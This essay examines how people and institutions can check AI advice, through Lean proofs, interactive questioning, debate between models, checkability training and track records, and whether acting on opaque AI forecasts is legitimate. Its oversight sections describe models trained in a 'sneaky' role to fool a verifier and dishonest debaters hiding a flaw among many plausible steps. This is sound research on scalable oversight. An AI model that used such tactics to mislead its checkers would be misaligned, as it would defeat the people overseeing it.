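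Checking that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean is a small task for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is short and rests on definitions that many people have read. The task can be much larger for other results. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files that OpenAI released with ten mathematical results in August 2026. The proofs, which a person would not need to read, were 379 times the size of the statements. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, where a reader would have hoped to find definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and OpenAI's records listed the reviewer as an AI agent. One statement, about a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes, was only 223 lines long, yet four weeks later people were still arguing over whether the result met the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist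 who had publicly read that statement and said what it meant.

People can also misread what a check covers. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

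The same would happen in law. Suppose the benefits office writes its rules in a formal language, and an AI system proves that the man with the spinal injury doesn't qualify. The proof may be flawless, but it assumes that the disputed definition of "most days" is right and that the neighbour's evidence of how often he needs help is accurate. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) wants AI systems to put the claims that decide consequential recommendations into a form that machines can check, but concedes that a valid proof may rest on false premises or that the question may be badly specified.

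An institution that wanted such proofs would therefore need someone whose job is to read the formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi suggest making this a named and credited role. In the benefits office, a lawyer who can read the formal language would be suitable. The definition of "most days" is short enough to print in the refusal letter.

### What mathematicians lose

Mathematicians want a proof to show why a theorem is true, so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the argument in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of several AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it does not prove. The Lean code proves everything, but mathematicians cannot learn much from it.

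In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI-generated results now often come from people who cannot answer questions or give talks about them. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers join the field. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity that a community loses if it stops training people.

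The loss may be temporary. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and nine mathematicians published a simplified human version of the proof the same day. Some of the difficulty with the Riemann proof was also avoidable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted he had made the proof needlessly long. Five days after its release, his colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

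A proof can be readable and still be wrong. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. If the only aim is to know whether the hypothesis is true, Alpöge's proof was much more useful, even though nobody could read it.

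Hundreds of mathematicians will probably spend years trying to understand the Riemann proof, but nobody will spend that long on one benefits refusal. A certified answer alone also gives an office no principle to apply to the next claimant.

### Questioning a model that argues for a claim

Few claims outside mathematics and software have a formal proof. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a way for a person to check a claim by questioning a language model that argues for it. The method draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak but careful verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying.

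Suppose a model produces a list of 20 payments to a claimant, with the claim that the list matches the bank's records exactly. An officer picks one row at random, asks the model for the bank entry that supports it, and compares both with the original record. If the claim is false, at least one row is wrong, so she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking a wrong row, whatever entry the model supplies. The chance q that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most 0.95.

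She may also make a mistake. If c is the chance that she carries out a check correctly, a false claim fails with a probability of at least c(1 − q). In the worst case every botched check counts as a pass, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. The officer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. With δ = 0.05, she accepts at 20. This keeps her risk within δ because the evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average. A false claim passes each check with a probability of at most q̄, and its evidence drops to zero if it fails. If more than one in twenty reviews of a false claim reached 20, the average would exceed the starting value of 1.

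A better check needs far fewer rounds. Instead of picking one row, the officer can toss a coin for each of the 20 rows and add up the rows that come up heads, once from the model's list and once from the bank's records. If a row is wrong, including it changes the difference between the two totals, so however the other coins land, the totals can match for at most one result of that row's coin. They therefore differ at least half the time, and q is at most 0.5. The table assumes that she carries out either check correctly 95% of the time and that the model gives an adequate answer 99% of the time.

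| | One random row | Total of randomly chosen rows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false claim passes if she checks correctly (q) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| The same, allowing for her mistakes (q̄) | 0.9525 | 0.525 |
| Effect of each pass on the evidence | × 1.05 | × 1.90 |
| Passes needed to reach 20 | 62 | 5 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | about 2% | about 74% |

The last row shows that the guaranteed chance of a true claim surviving falls as the review gets longer. The claim is sure to survive a round only if the model answers adequately and the officer checks correctly, which happens 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% of the time. Over 5 rounds the guaranteed chance falls to 74%, and over 62 rounds to about 2%. The real chance could be higher, since some mistakes do no harm.

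Picking random rows is a poor way to catch a single error. If the officer checked all 20 rows once, a list with one wrong row would still have only a 5% chance of passing, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct list would be about 29% instead of 2%. Longer lists don't help, because the number of random picks needed is always about three times the number of rows. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a conference schedule with 100 requirements would have to pass more than 300 checks. Random checking is useful when one check can expose an error anywhere in the claim, as the coin-toss check does.

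A check like that is usually harder to carry out. If the officer adds up the rows correctly only 80% of the time, she needs 6 passes and the guarantee falls from 74% to about 25%. Zhang and colleagues model this trade-off and find cases in which five small checks meet both error targets but one exact check of the whole claim does not, because people so often get the exact check wrong. But they had to assume how difficult each check was, and when they halved the assumed difficulty of the exact check, it met the targets too.

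The officer can follow up her suspicions and keep the guarantee as long as she still makes some random checks. Suppose she tosses a coin before each round to decide whether to make a random check or ask a question of her own. If her own questions catch nothing, q rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and she needs 12 passes instead of 5.

The 5% limit applies to the share of false claims that the officer accepts, so more than 5% of the claims she accepts can be false. Suppose the model makes 1,000 claims and 900 are false. The officer might accept 45 of the false ones and 74 of the 100 true ones, so 38% of the claims she accepted would be false. The limit also applies only to a single review of a claim. A model that could revise a false claim and resubmit it fourteen times might have about an even chance of getting some version accepted.

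Nobody has tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the fixed checks and threshold that the guarantee requires. On one set of difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On a harder set, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Asking more questions apparently helped little when the problems were too hard for Haiku to check.

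### Debate between models

An officer may not know which question to ask, but a second model could find it for her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so honest arguments would tend to win. If a model told the officer that nothing in a 300-page medical file supported the man's claim, its opponent would only have to point to supporting evidence on page 212, and she could read that page herself.

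"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two competing systems picked a few pixels to support different answers, and the judge, a simple program, saw only those pixels. It named the right digit 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen this way, compared with 59.4% with random pixels.

Experiments with human judges have mostly used questions about long stories that the judges could not read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that showing people a short argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who argued over several rounds and could quote the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters,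 and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

Those judges could have answered the questions if they had read the story, so they lacked information more than ability. A judge who hears two models argue about nerve conduction may not be able to follow even the decisive passage. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a more realistic dispute by asking people with differing views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. People judged more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after consulting one. However, experts could still mark these claims as true or false.

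Debate can also fail when both sides have unlimited patience. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps, one of which must be wrong, without anyone being able to tell which. The honest debater can truthfully say that there is a flaw somewhere, but a judge cannot tell whether that is a bluff. Later designs try to limit this tactic and have mathematical guarantees under certain assumptions, but they define the human's answers to small questions as correct.

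### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and rewarded a larger model for convincing it, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role. Repeating this over several rounds made the small model harder to fool and the helpful solutions clearer.

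People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. They got worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky ones. When the researchers trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. That model was more accurate than the checkable one, so an institution that wanted work it could check might have to accept more mistakes in the work before checking.

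A more checkable model could still leave fewer mistakes uncaught, even if it makes more of them. Suppose one model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and its reviewers catch 10, leaving 40. If a more checkable model makes 70 and its reviewers catch 50, only 20 remain. These figures are only an illustration, and the experiment used problems with a single right answer. Checkability training also needs many such answers to determine which solutions to reward, and benefits offices have no list of correct interpretations of a phrase like "most days".

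### Track records and blind tests

If nobody can check a piece of advice, people can still check the adviser by counting how often its past advice turned out to be right. An adviser who is wrong 5% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting 59 cases right in a row, so 59 successes without a failure are decent evidence of an error rate below 5%. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. This kind of test can easily miss rare disasters. If a model makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

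Forecasts need a different score, because a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance is not wrong if the day stays dry. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of such days, but it is easy to be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score distinguishes useful forecasts from ones that are only calibrated. It averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain), so lower is better. Saying 30% every day scores 0.21, while a calibrated forecaster who says 90% on 25 of the days and 10% on the other 75 scores 0.09.

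A track record is good evidence only if nobody could choose which cases to include. In a blind test, the model must answer before the outcome is known, on cases it has not seen in training, and the graders do not know which answers came from the model. The result holds only for the version tested, though a quick retest on the old cases would show how much an update has changed the model's answers.

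Institutions can test their human reviewers in much the same way. Airports add images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A benefits office could slip faulty recommendations into its officers' queues and count how many they catch, as long as it removed them before anyone received a letter. The results would give an estimate of c, which Zhang and colleagues assume. The estimate would still be an average, though, and officers could catch fewer errors than that if a model presented them persuasively.

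Acting on advice can prevent anyone from getting the evidence needed to check it. If a model recommends detaining 200 of 1,000 defendants before trial and the judge follows it, nobody will find out how many of the 200 would have come back to court, because the record will cover only the 800 who were released. A court could learn more by releasing a random few of the 200, but that decision would be hard to justify if one of them hurt someone. The benefits office could check its refusals more easily, by sending a nurse to visit a random sample of the people it refused.

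### Which decisions have a check

A warning against combining two drugs is among the easiest kinds of advice to check. If a model's advice is not to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol, a doctor can look up the pair in a minute and find that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage the muscles. Confirming that a patient's ten medicines are safe together takes longer, because the doctor would have to look up 45 pairs, and a missing entry might mean only that nobody has studied that pair.

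A forecast can be checked against what happens, but too late for the person who must act on it. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town can judge the model only by how it did with earlier storms. That record is a sound basis for trusting the forecast if the model has forecast hundreds of storms and this one is ordinary.

Advice on criminal sentences can be checked only in part. A clerk can check that the model used the right guideline, that the cases it cited exist and that it subtracted the right number of days for time already spent in custody. Researchers can test a prediction of reoffending on people who have been released, with the difficulty just described. But nothing that happens later will show whether a burglar deserved three years or four. If he never offends again, the sentence may have worked or he may have been ready to stop anyway, but neither would show what he deserved.

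Some parts of a budget recommendation can be checked separately. Suppose a model advises a council to close two libraries, saving £600,000 a year, and to spend the money on 24,000 home care visits at £25 each. Anyone can check the multiplication, an accountant can check the savings against the libraries' accounts, and next year's bills will show whether £25 was realistic. These checks don't show whether the visits are worth more than the libraries.

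### Values and one-off decisions

Every method of checking needs something to compare the advice with. A proof checker needs a formal statement, so somebody would first have to write down how many care visits are worth as much as one library. The proof would then show that the recommendation follows from that figure, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about the figure itself. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees because q, the chance that a false claim passes, has no meaning for a claim that is neither true nor false. Two models debating the libraries may raise points that the councillors had missed, but without a known correct answer, no one can check whether the winning argument was better or only more persuasive.

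Track records don't help here either. A model could agree with experienced judges on 95% of sentences partly because it, like them, sentences young men too harshly. If judges rated the sentences without knowing which came from a computer, their prejudice for or against computers wouldn't affect the ratings, but that harshness toward young men still would.

One-off decisions are hard to check even when everyone agrees on the aim. When a new virus appears, a government that wants to save lives may have a week to decide whether to close its schools. A model's record on seasonal flu may not apply to a different disease, and the country will see the results of only one choice. If it closes the schools and deaths stay low, supporters will credit the closure and critics will say it was never needed. Comparing regions that chose differently can help later, but seldom before the government has to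 decide.

People who decide such questions without AI face the same difficulty, so it is hardly an objection to AI in particular. But it limits how much an institution can gain from better checking. Such checking can still help the council reject a plan with arithmetic errors and the government reject a forecast from a model that has failed before, which may remove most of the bad options.

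## Whether institutions may act on reasons they do not understand

Suppose an institution has checked an adviser as thoroughly as it can, and the adviser's record is excellent, but nobody can follow its reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether the institution may act on the advice.

Every autumn a health ministry receives a vaccine against a winter lung infection, but the first doses cover only 20 of the country's 100 districts. It wants to send them where the infection will put the most people in hospital. For six winters it recorded an AI system's forecasts without acting on them. On average the system named 16 of the 20 worst-hit districts in advance, and the ministry's epidemiologists named 12. This year the epidemiologists expect the main port to be among the worst hit, but the system ranks it 31st and puts a farming district in the top 20 instead. The system combines thousands of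 measurements in a way that no official can follow. A 70-year-old woman with damaged lungs who lives near the port wants to know why she must wait until January for a dose.

### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues would let the ministry follow the system if it is both reliable and justifiable. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. People can reasonably trust something without understanding how it works, as London argued about drugs.
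2. Institutions owe people an acceptable ethical justification for how a decision distributes benefits and harms.
3. Officials can justify the use of an opaque system by examining its results, the procedure around it, or both.
4. So an institution may rely on a reliable and justifiable system that it cannot explain.

They add that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it. Imagine a simple kidney allocation program that anyone can read. It weighs all the right factors, but also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less.

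The example also counts against their view, because people learn about the sports car only by reading the program. An opaque system could apply the same rule for years. An auditor could discover it by comparing patients with and without sports cars, but only if someone thought to ask about cars.

In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns Black patients away four times as often as white ones. The policy may be defensible if the white patients are sicker, but much less so if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. To find out, somebody must examine how the hospital measures sickness or test the patients again. Justifying a decision can therefore require some knowledge of its causes, though not necessarily of a model's internal workings.

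Even if no one can understand the system's reasons, someone still has to justify the decision. Babic and colleagues think people must do this, because machines are good at retrieving facts but not at settling conflicts between values. The ministry's officials can tell the woman that they send the first doses where they expect to keep the most people out of hospital, and that this system has predicted those places better than anyone else. They can defend both claims without understanding the model.

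Officials could not justify the ranking if the system had also chosen the aim. For example, the ministry might have asked only where the doses would do the most good, leaving the system to weigh deaths against long illnesses, and the old against the young, in a way nobody could state. A second model could draft a justification, but Babic and colleagues oppose automating that task. The system's record would not help either, because no hospital figures could show that it had struck the right balance. Babic and colleagues' argument therefore works best when officials choose the aim and use the system only to forecast.

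### What officials owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, objects that a good justification shows only that officials used their power for a good purpose. They must also use it in the right way, which he calls legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls authority. He argues as follows:

1. Except where the stakes are overwhelming, officials may exercise power only with both legitimacy and authority.
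2. Both depend on publicity, which means that reasonably competent citizens can find out whether officials meet these standards.
3. Citizens cannot find this out unless officials can explain how they decide, including how they use computer systems.
4. So officials owe explanations, mainly to the political community as a whole.

To support the second step, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She may be a constable, but you cannot tell, and Lazar doubts that the town has given her any authority over you.

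A better track record does not give an AI system or its operator the authority to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, describe a brilliant investor who would manage a wasteful friend's money better than the friend does, but is not entitled to take it over. A ministry that uses an AI system to distribute vaccines is in a stronger position if parliament gave it that job. The company that built the system may not have been given any such authority. If its engineers decided to count one child in hospital as equal to two adults, they made public policy without anyone's permission.

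Lazar requires officials to be able to explain, when asked, what rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, who is responsible for it, and whether a small change in the data would have changed the result. They need not give a personal explanation of every decision, and they can show sensitive material to elected representatives in confidence. The ministry could publish most of the required information, and Caputo's audits would supply some of it. The ministry could also run the forecast 100 times with slightly altered data. If the port reached the top 20 in only two runs, its ranking would be fairly robust, but if it did so in 45, whether it made the top 20 would be close to chance.

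The ministry would find it harder to show that the system relies on things that matter, which Lazar also wants. He compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. She directs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But she has only been lucky, while the ministry has six winters of evidence. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast is surely directing her own life, even if she knows no meteorology. The horoscope comparison would be more worrying if the ministry let the system choose its aims.

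A patient would probably prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar considers this objection and replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator. He thinks medicine can tolerate opacity because researchers can measure results in trials and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. The ministry has good evidence of results, but residents may trust it less than their doctors, especially if an election is coming and the farming district is a marginal seat. Lazar also points out that people may need explanations most when a decision is unjustified, and the officials who made it are unlikely to volunteer that fact.

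### What officials owe the woman near the port

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations because they have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes representing their interests to decision-makers, planning their lives around known rules and getting mistakes corrected. The interest is especially important in institutions that people cannot avoid and whose officials hold power over them. She argues that opaque decisions threaten this interest, that only explanations can adequately protect it, and that they do so without too great a burden.

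The problem of unexplained decisions is older than computers. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what crime he is accused of. He cannot obey rules he does not know or answer a charge that nobody has stated. Vredenburgh thinks institutions should explain their rules, the reasons for them and how they affect the population, with experts available free of charge to provide the explanations.

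Knowing the rules would hardly help the woman near the port plan, since she cannot do much to move her district up the list, but it could help correct a mistake. Suppose the port's largest hospital changed its software two years ago and has since reported only two-thirds of its lung patients. If the ministry announced that past admissions strongly affect the forecast, a doctor at the hospital might notice the problem. The woman could also argue about the aim without a full account of the model, for instance by saying that people with damaged lungs should come first wherever they live.

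Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments sometimes lead to different results. If the ministry explained everything to a parliamentary committee in secret, Lazar might be satisfied, but the doctor would never learn that the hospital's figures mattered. If a company took over vaccine distribution without permission but gave every resident a clear explanation and an appeal, it would protect much of what Vredenburgh cares about. Lazar would still object that nobody had authorised the company. He regards the two arguments as complementary.

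According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation, which they think is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Such a right could also do harm. Suppose the best system that officials can fully explain would identify 13 of the worst-hit districts instead of 16, and that sending doses to a worst-hit district keeps 60 more people out of hospital than sending them elsewhere. Choosing the explainable system would put 180 more people in hospital. Vredenburgh counts a burden as tolerable only if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it, and those 180 people seem to have good grounds to reject this one. Her best reply is that the right covers rules and general causes, which the ministry can explain while keeping the more accurate system. But that gives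 the woman less than she asked for, because she still won't know why the port is 31st.

### Reasons that citizens could accept

Theories of public reason, which owe most to the American philosopher John Rawls, require the state to justify its power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. Under these theories, the ministry could defend its list by citing uncontroversial science but not scripture.

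The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure applies this idea to AI, arguing that organisations that make decisions about people's vital interests must give reasons that others can examine. Human reasoning is often obscure too, but to make up for this, courts and hospitals have procedures that test individual judgments and produce reasons for them. Maclure sees no equivalent for opaque AI and concludes that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions.

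In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva replies that the equivalent already exists. Before a medical tool reaches patients, it may have to pass an ethics board, several stages of trials, a regulator, a review of its cost and quality, and professional guidelines. Citizens can examine the reasons these bodies give without knowing how the tool works. Da Silva extends the argument to health ministries that ration treatment, using a test by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Under this test, a decision must be public, rest on relevant reasons that those affected can be expected to accept, and be open to appeal, and regulation must guarantee all three conditions. The vaccine ministry could pass that test with an opaque forecast.

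Da Silva commits only to defending the use of lower-risk tools, and wants stronger testing and outside audits for tools that keep learning after approval. Deciding who gets a vaccine first may not be low-risk.

Accessible evidence of reliability seems to be enough for the forecast itself. Anyone can compare the system's six lists with the hospital figures for those winters. But the evidence does not show whether the ministry should count hospital admissions, deaths or months of illness. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason often gives no answer to such detailed questions. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about settling such questions democratically, because a vote can give citizens equal influence even when they cannot agree.

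An accurate forecast can also hide an injustice. Da Silva imagines a tool that has performed very well for years with many kinds of patients, but a SHAP analysis then gives a bizarre account of which inputs matter. Da Silva would keep using the tool and treat the result as a reason for further research. This is sensible for a tool that recommends treatments for depression, but riskier for one that rations vaccines. Suppose the analysis suggested that the port ranks low because many residents speak a foreign language at home. They might catch the infection as often as anyone else but avoid hospitals because they cannot talk to the staff. The forecast of few admissions would then be correct, but the ministry would be wrong to conclude that these residents need fewer doses. The six-winter record could not reveal this mistake, because it measures success by admissions.

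Garofalo's *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification* (2023) does not discuss AI, but it offers a way to decide how strict the requirement should be. Many political liberals think a law is illegitimate unless the state can justify it with public reasons, while some critics treat such a justification as only one point in a law's favour. Garofalo argues that states have good reason to set up institutions that require public justification, much as they might have good reason to choose a parliamentary system over a presidential one. A state could legitimately decide that the drawbacks are too great. But once it has such institutions, officials must justify each law and policy, and may not reconsider the requirement whenever it is inconvenient.

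He compares this to friendship. If I keep asking myself whether to exploit a friend, the friendship is unsettled even if I never do. On this view, a parliament could decide openly, well before winter, that a published record is enough to justify a vaccine forecast, while still requiring officials to give full reasons for the aims. A minister who dropped the requirement in November because this year's model looked especially good would be acting like the unreliable friend.

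### How much weight to give the system

Even if the ministry is allowed to use the system, an official still has to decide what to do when its advice contradicts her colleagues' advice. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this view is based on track records.

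Suppose the official has to choose the worse-hit of two districts 100 times. The system would be right 80 times and her epidemiologists 60 times, with independent errors. They would disagree 44 times, and the system would be right in 32 of those cases. She would do worse by giving the epidemiologists some weight, even though that may seem fair. If she sided with them in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right 70 times, ten fewer than if she always followed the system.

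Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemptionism is especially dangerous with AI. A system's success can lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, but a system may give no such warning. And a doctor who abandons her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has no reasoning left to work with. Lange would have people treat a reliable system's output as one weighty reason among others. They should normally defer to it, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

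- The question falls outside the field in which others have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception can make the official right more often than complete deference would. Suppose that in 10 of the 44 disagreements the epidemiologists have fresh information, such as an outbreak on a ship that has just docked, and they are right in 8 of those 10. If the official overrules the system only in those cases, she will be right 86 times out of 100. Overruling the system helps only if she can pick out cases in which the epidemiologists are right more often than not.

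A preemptionist could accept Lange's first two exceptions, since a system that is biased or working outside its field is hardly an authority on the question. The two views differ more over new evidence, where Lange's approach is difficult to apply. The ministry's officials know far more about their subject than the judges Brewer worried about, but they cannot see how the system weighs its data. The official can check whether that data includes the outbreak. If it doesn't, she can add it and run the forecast again, as Lange suggests, which is safer than guessing how much the outbreak should change the forecast.

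Lange thinks few current systems deserve this much deference. He expects narrow, well-tested tools for reading medical images to come closest.

### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

These arguments mostly concern one decision at a time. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) warns about what happens when such decisions accumulate. He uses "algocracy" to mean a way of governing in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He worries that people will give algorithms a larger role because algorithms get better results, not that computers will seize power.

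Danaher builds on an argument that the philosopher David Estlund examined as a threat to democracy:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, however people arrive at them, and we should judge public decisions partly by those outcomes.
2. Some people are better than others at identifying the best outcomes.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.
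4. So a small, knowledgeable group should govern.

In Danaher's version of the argument, algorithms take the place of the knowledgeable group. He thinks legitimacy depends both on good results and on letting people understand and take part in decisions, so a gain in one can mean a loss in the other. He is pessimistic about both possible responses. Resisting the algorithms would mean giving up real benefits, and he doubts that people can find a satisfactory way to live with them.

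In the ministry's case, the system might allocate vaccines this year, choose sites for ambulance stations next year and later recommend which hospitals to close. Its record might justify each step. But after ten years, officials at a public meeting might be unable to explain the plan for a woman's local hospital or judge her objections to it. Human approval would not help much because, as Danaher notes, people who cannot interpret a system may be poorly equipped to second-guess it.

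The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to authority. The brilliant investor's friend has good reason to ask for advice, but not to hand over his bank account. Citizens could similarly use the forecasts and still decide what they want. However, they need to know what they would give up with each choice. People deciding whether to keep a rural hospital open should know how many lives the same money could save elsewhere, and if only the system can estimate that, they will depend on it even when they debate their aims. Letting people set the aims therefore protects the public less as systems take over more of the forecasting.

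### Lost skill and dependence on the supplier

People who rely on an adviser can lose the ability to manage without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

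Lange expects his approach to slow this loss because experts have to keep looking for reasons to overrule the system. But looking for exceptions gives them less practice than forecasting themselves. If the ministry's officials follow the system 90 times out of 100, their epidemiologists will seldom make a forecast that matters, and the ministry will be tempted not to replace those who retire. Once nobody can recognise the ten cases where the ministry should overrule the system, it will be right 80 times instead of 86. It may not notice the decline, because 80 is still far better than its experts managed alone.

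The ministry could also miss a much larger error. Suppose an update reduces the system's accuracy from 80% to 65%. The ministry now sends vaccine wherever the system recommends, so a quiet winter in the farming district could mean that the vaccine worked or that the infection was never going to be severe there. Counting how often the system disagrees with the epidemiologists would hardly help, because the rate would rise only from 44 in 100 to 47. Someone would have to examine the disagreements and recognise which of the system's rankings were absurd, which takes expertise the ministry has stopped paying for.

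Park makes a similar argument about mathematicians. Automated water plants still need engineers who understand water chemistry, because every complex system eventually fails in a way its designers did not foresee. Such people take years to train, so one burst of funding is not enough. In 1984 a committee of the US National Research Council warned that federal support for mathematics had declined. Funding then rose substantially but never reached the committee's targets, and the commitment faded within a decade.

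Park also worries about who controls the systems. A few private companies build the most capable ones, and outsiders have limited access to the models and data. He calls "indispensability without intelligibility" a dangerous bargain and wants public institutions to have enough access and expertise to evaluate the systems themselves. If the vaccine supplier doubled its price or withdrew the version the ministry had tested, the ministry would have to accept the change or return to forecasts its staff might no longer know how to make.

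The ministry could reduce this risk by insisting on a contract that lets it keep and run the version it tested. It could also pay a small team to make its own forecasts every autumn before seeing the system's list. That team would be an obvious target for budget cuts, because its forecasts would usually be worse than the system's. Without the team, the ministry would still have the legal power to reject the system's advice, but nobody there could tell when to reject it.
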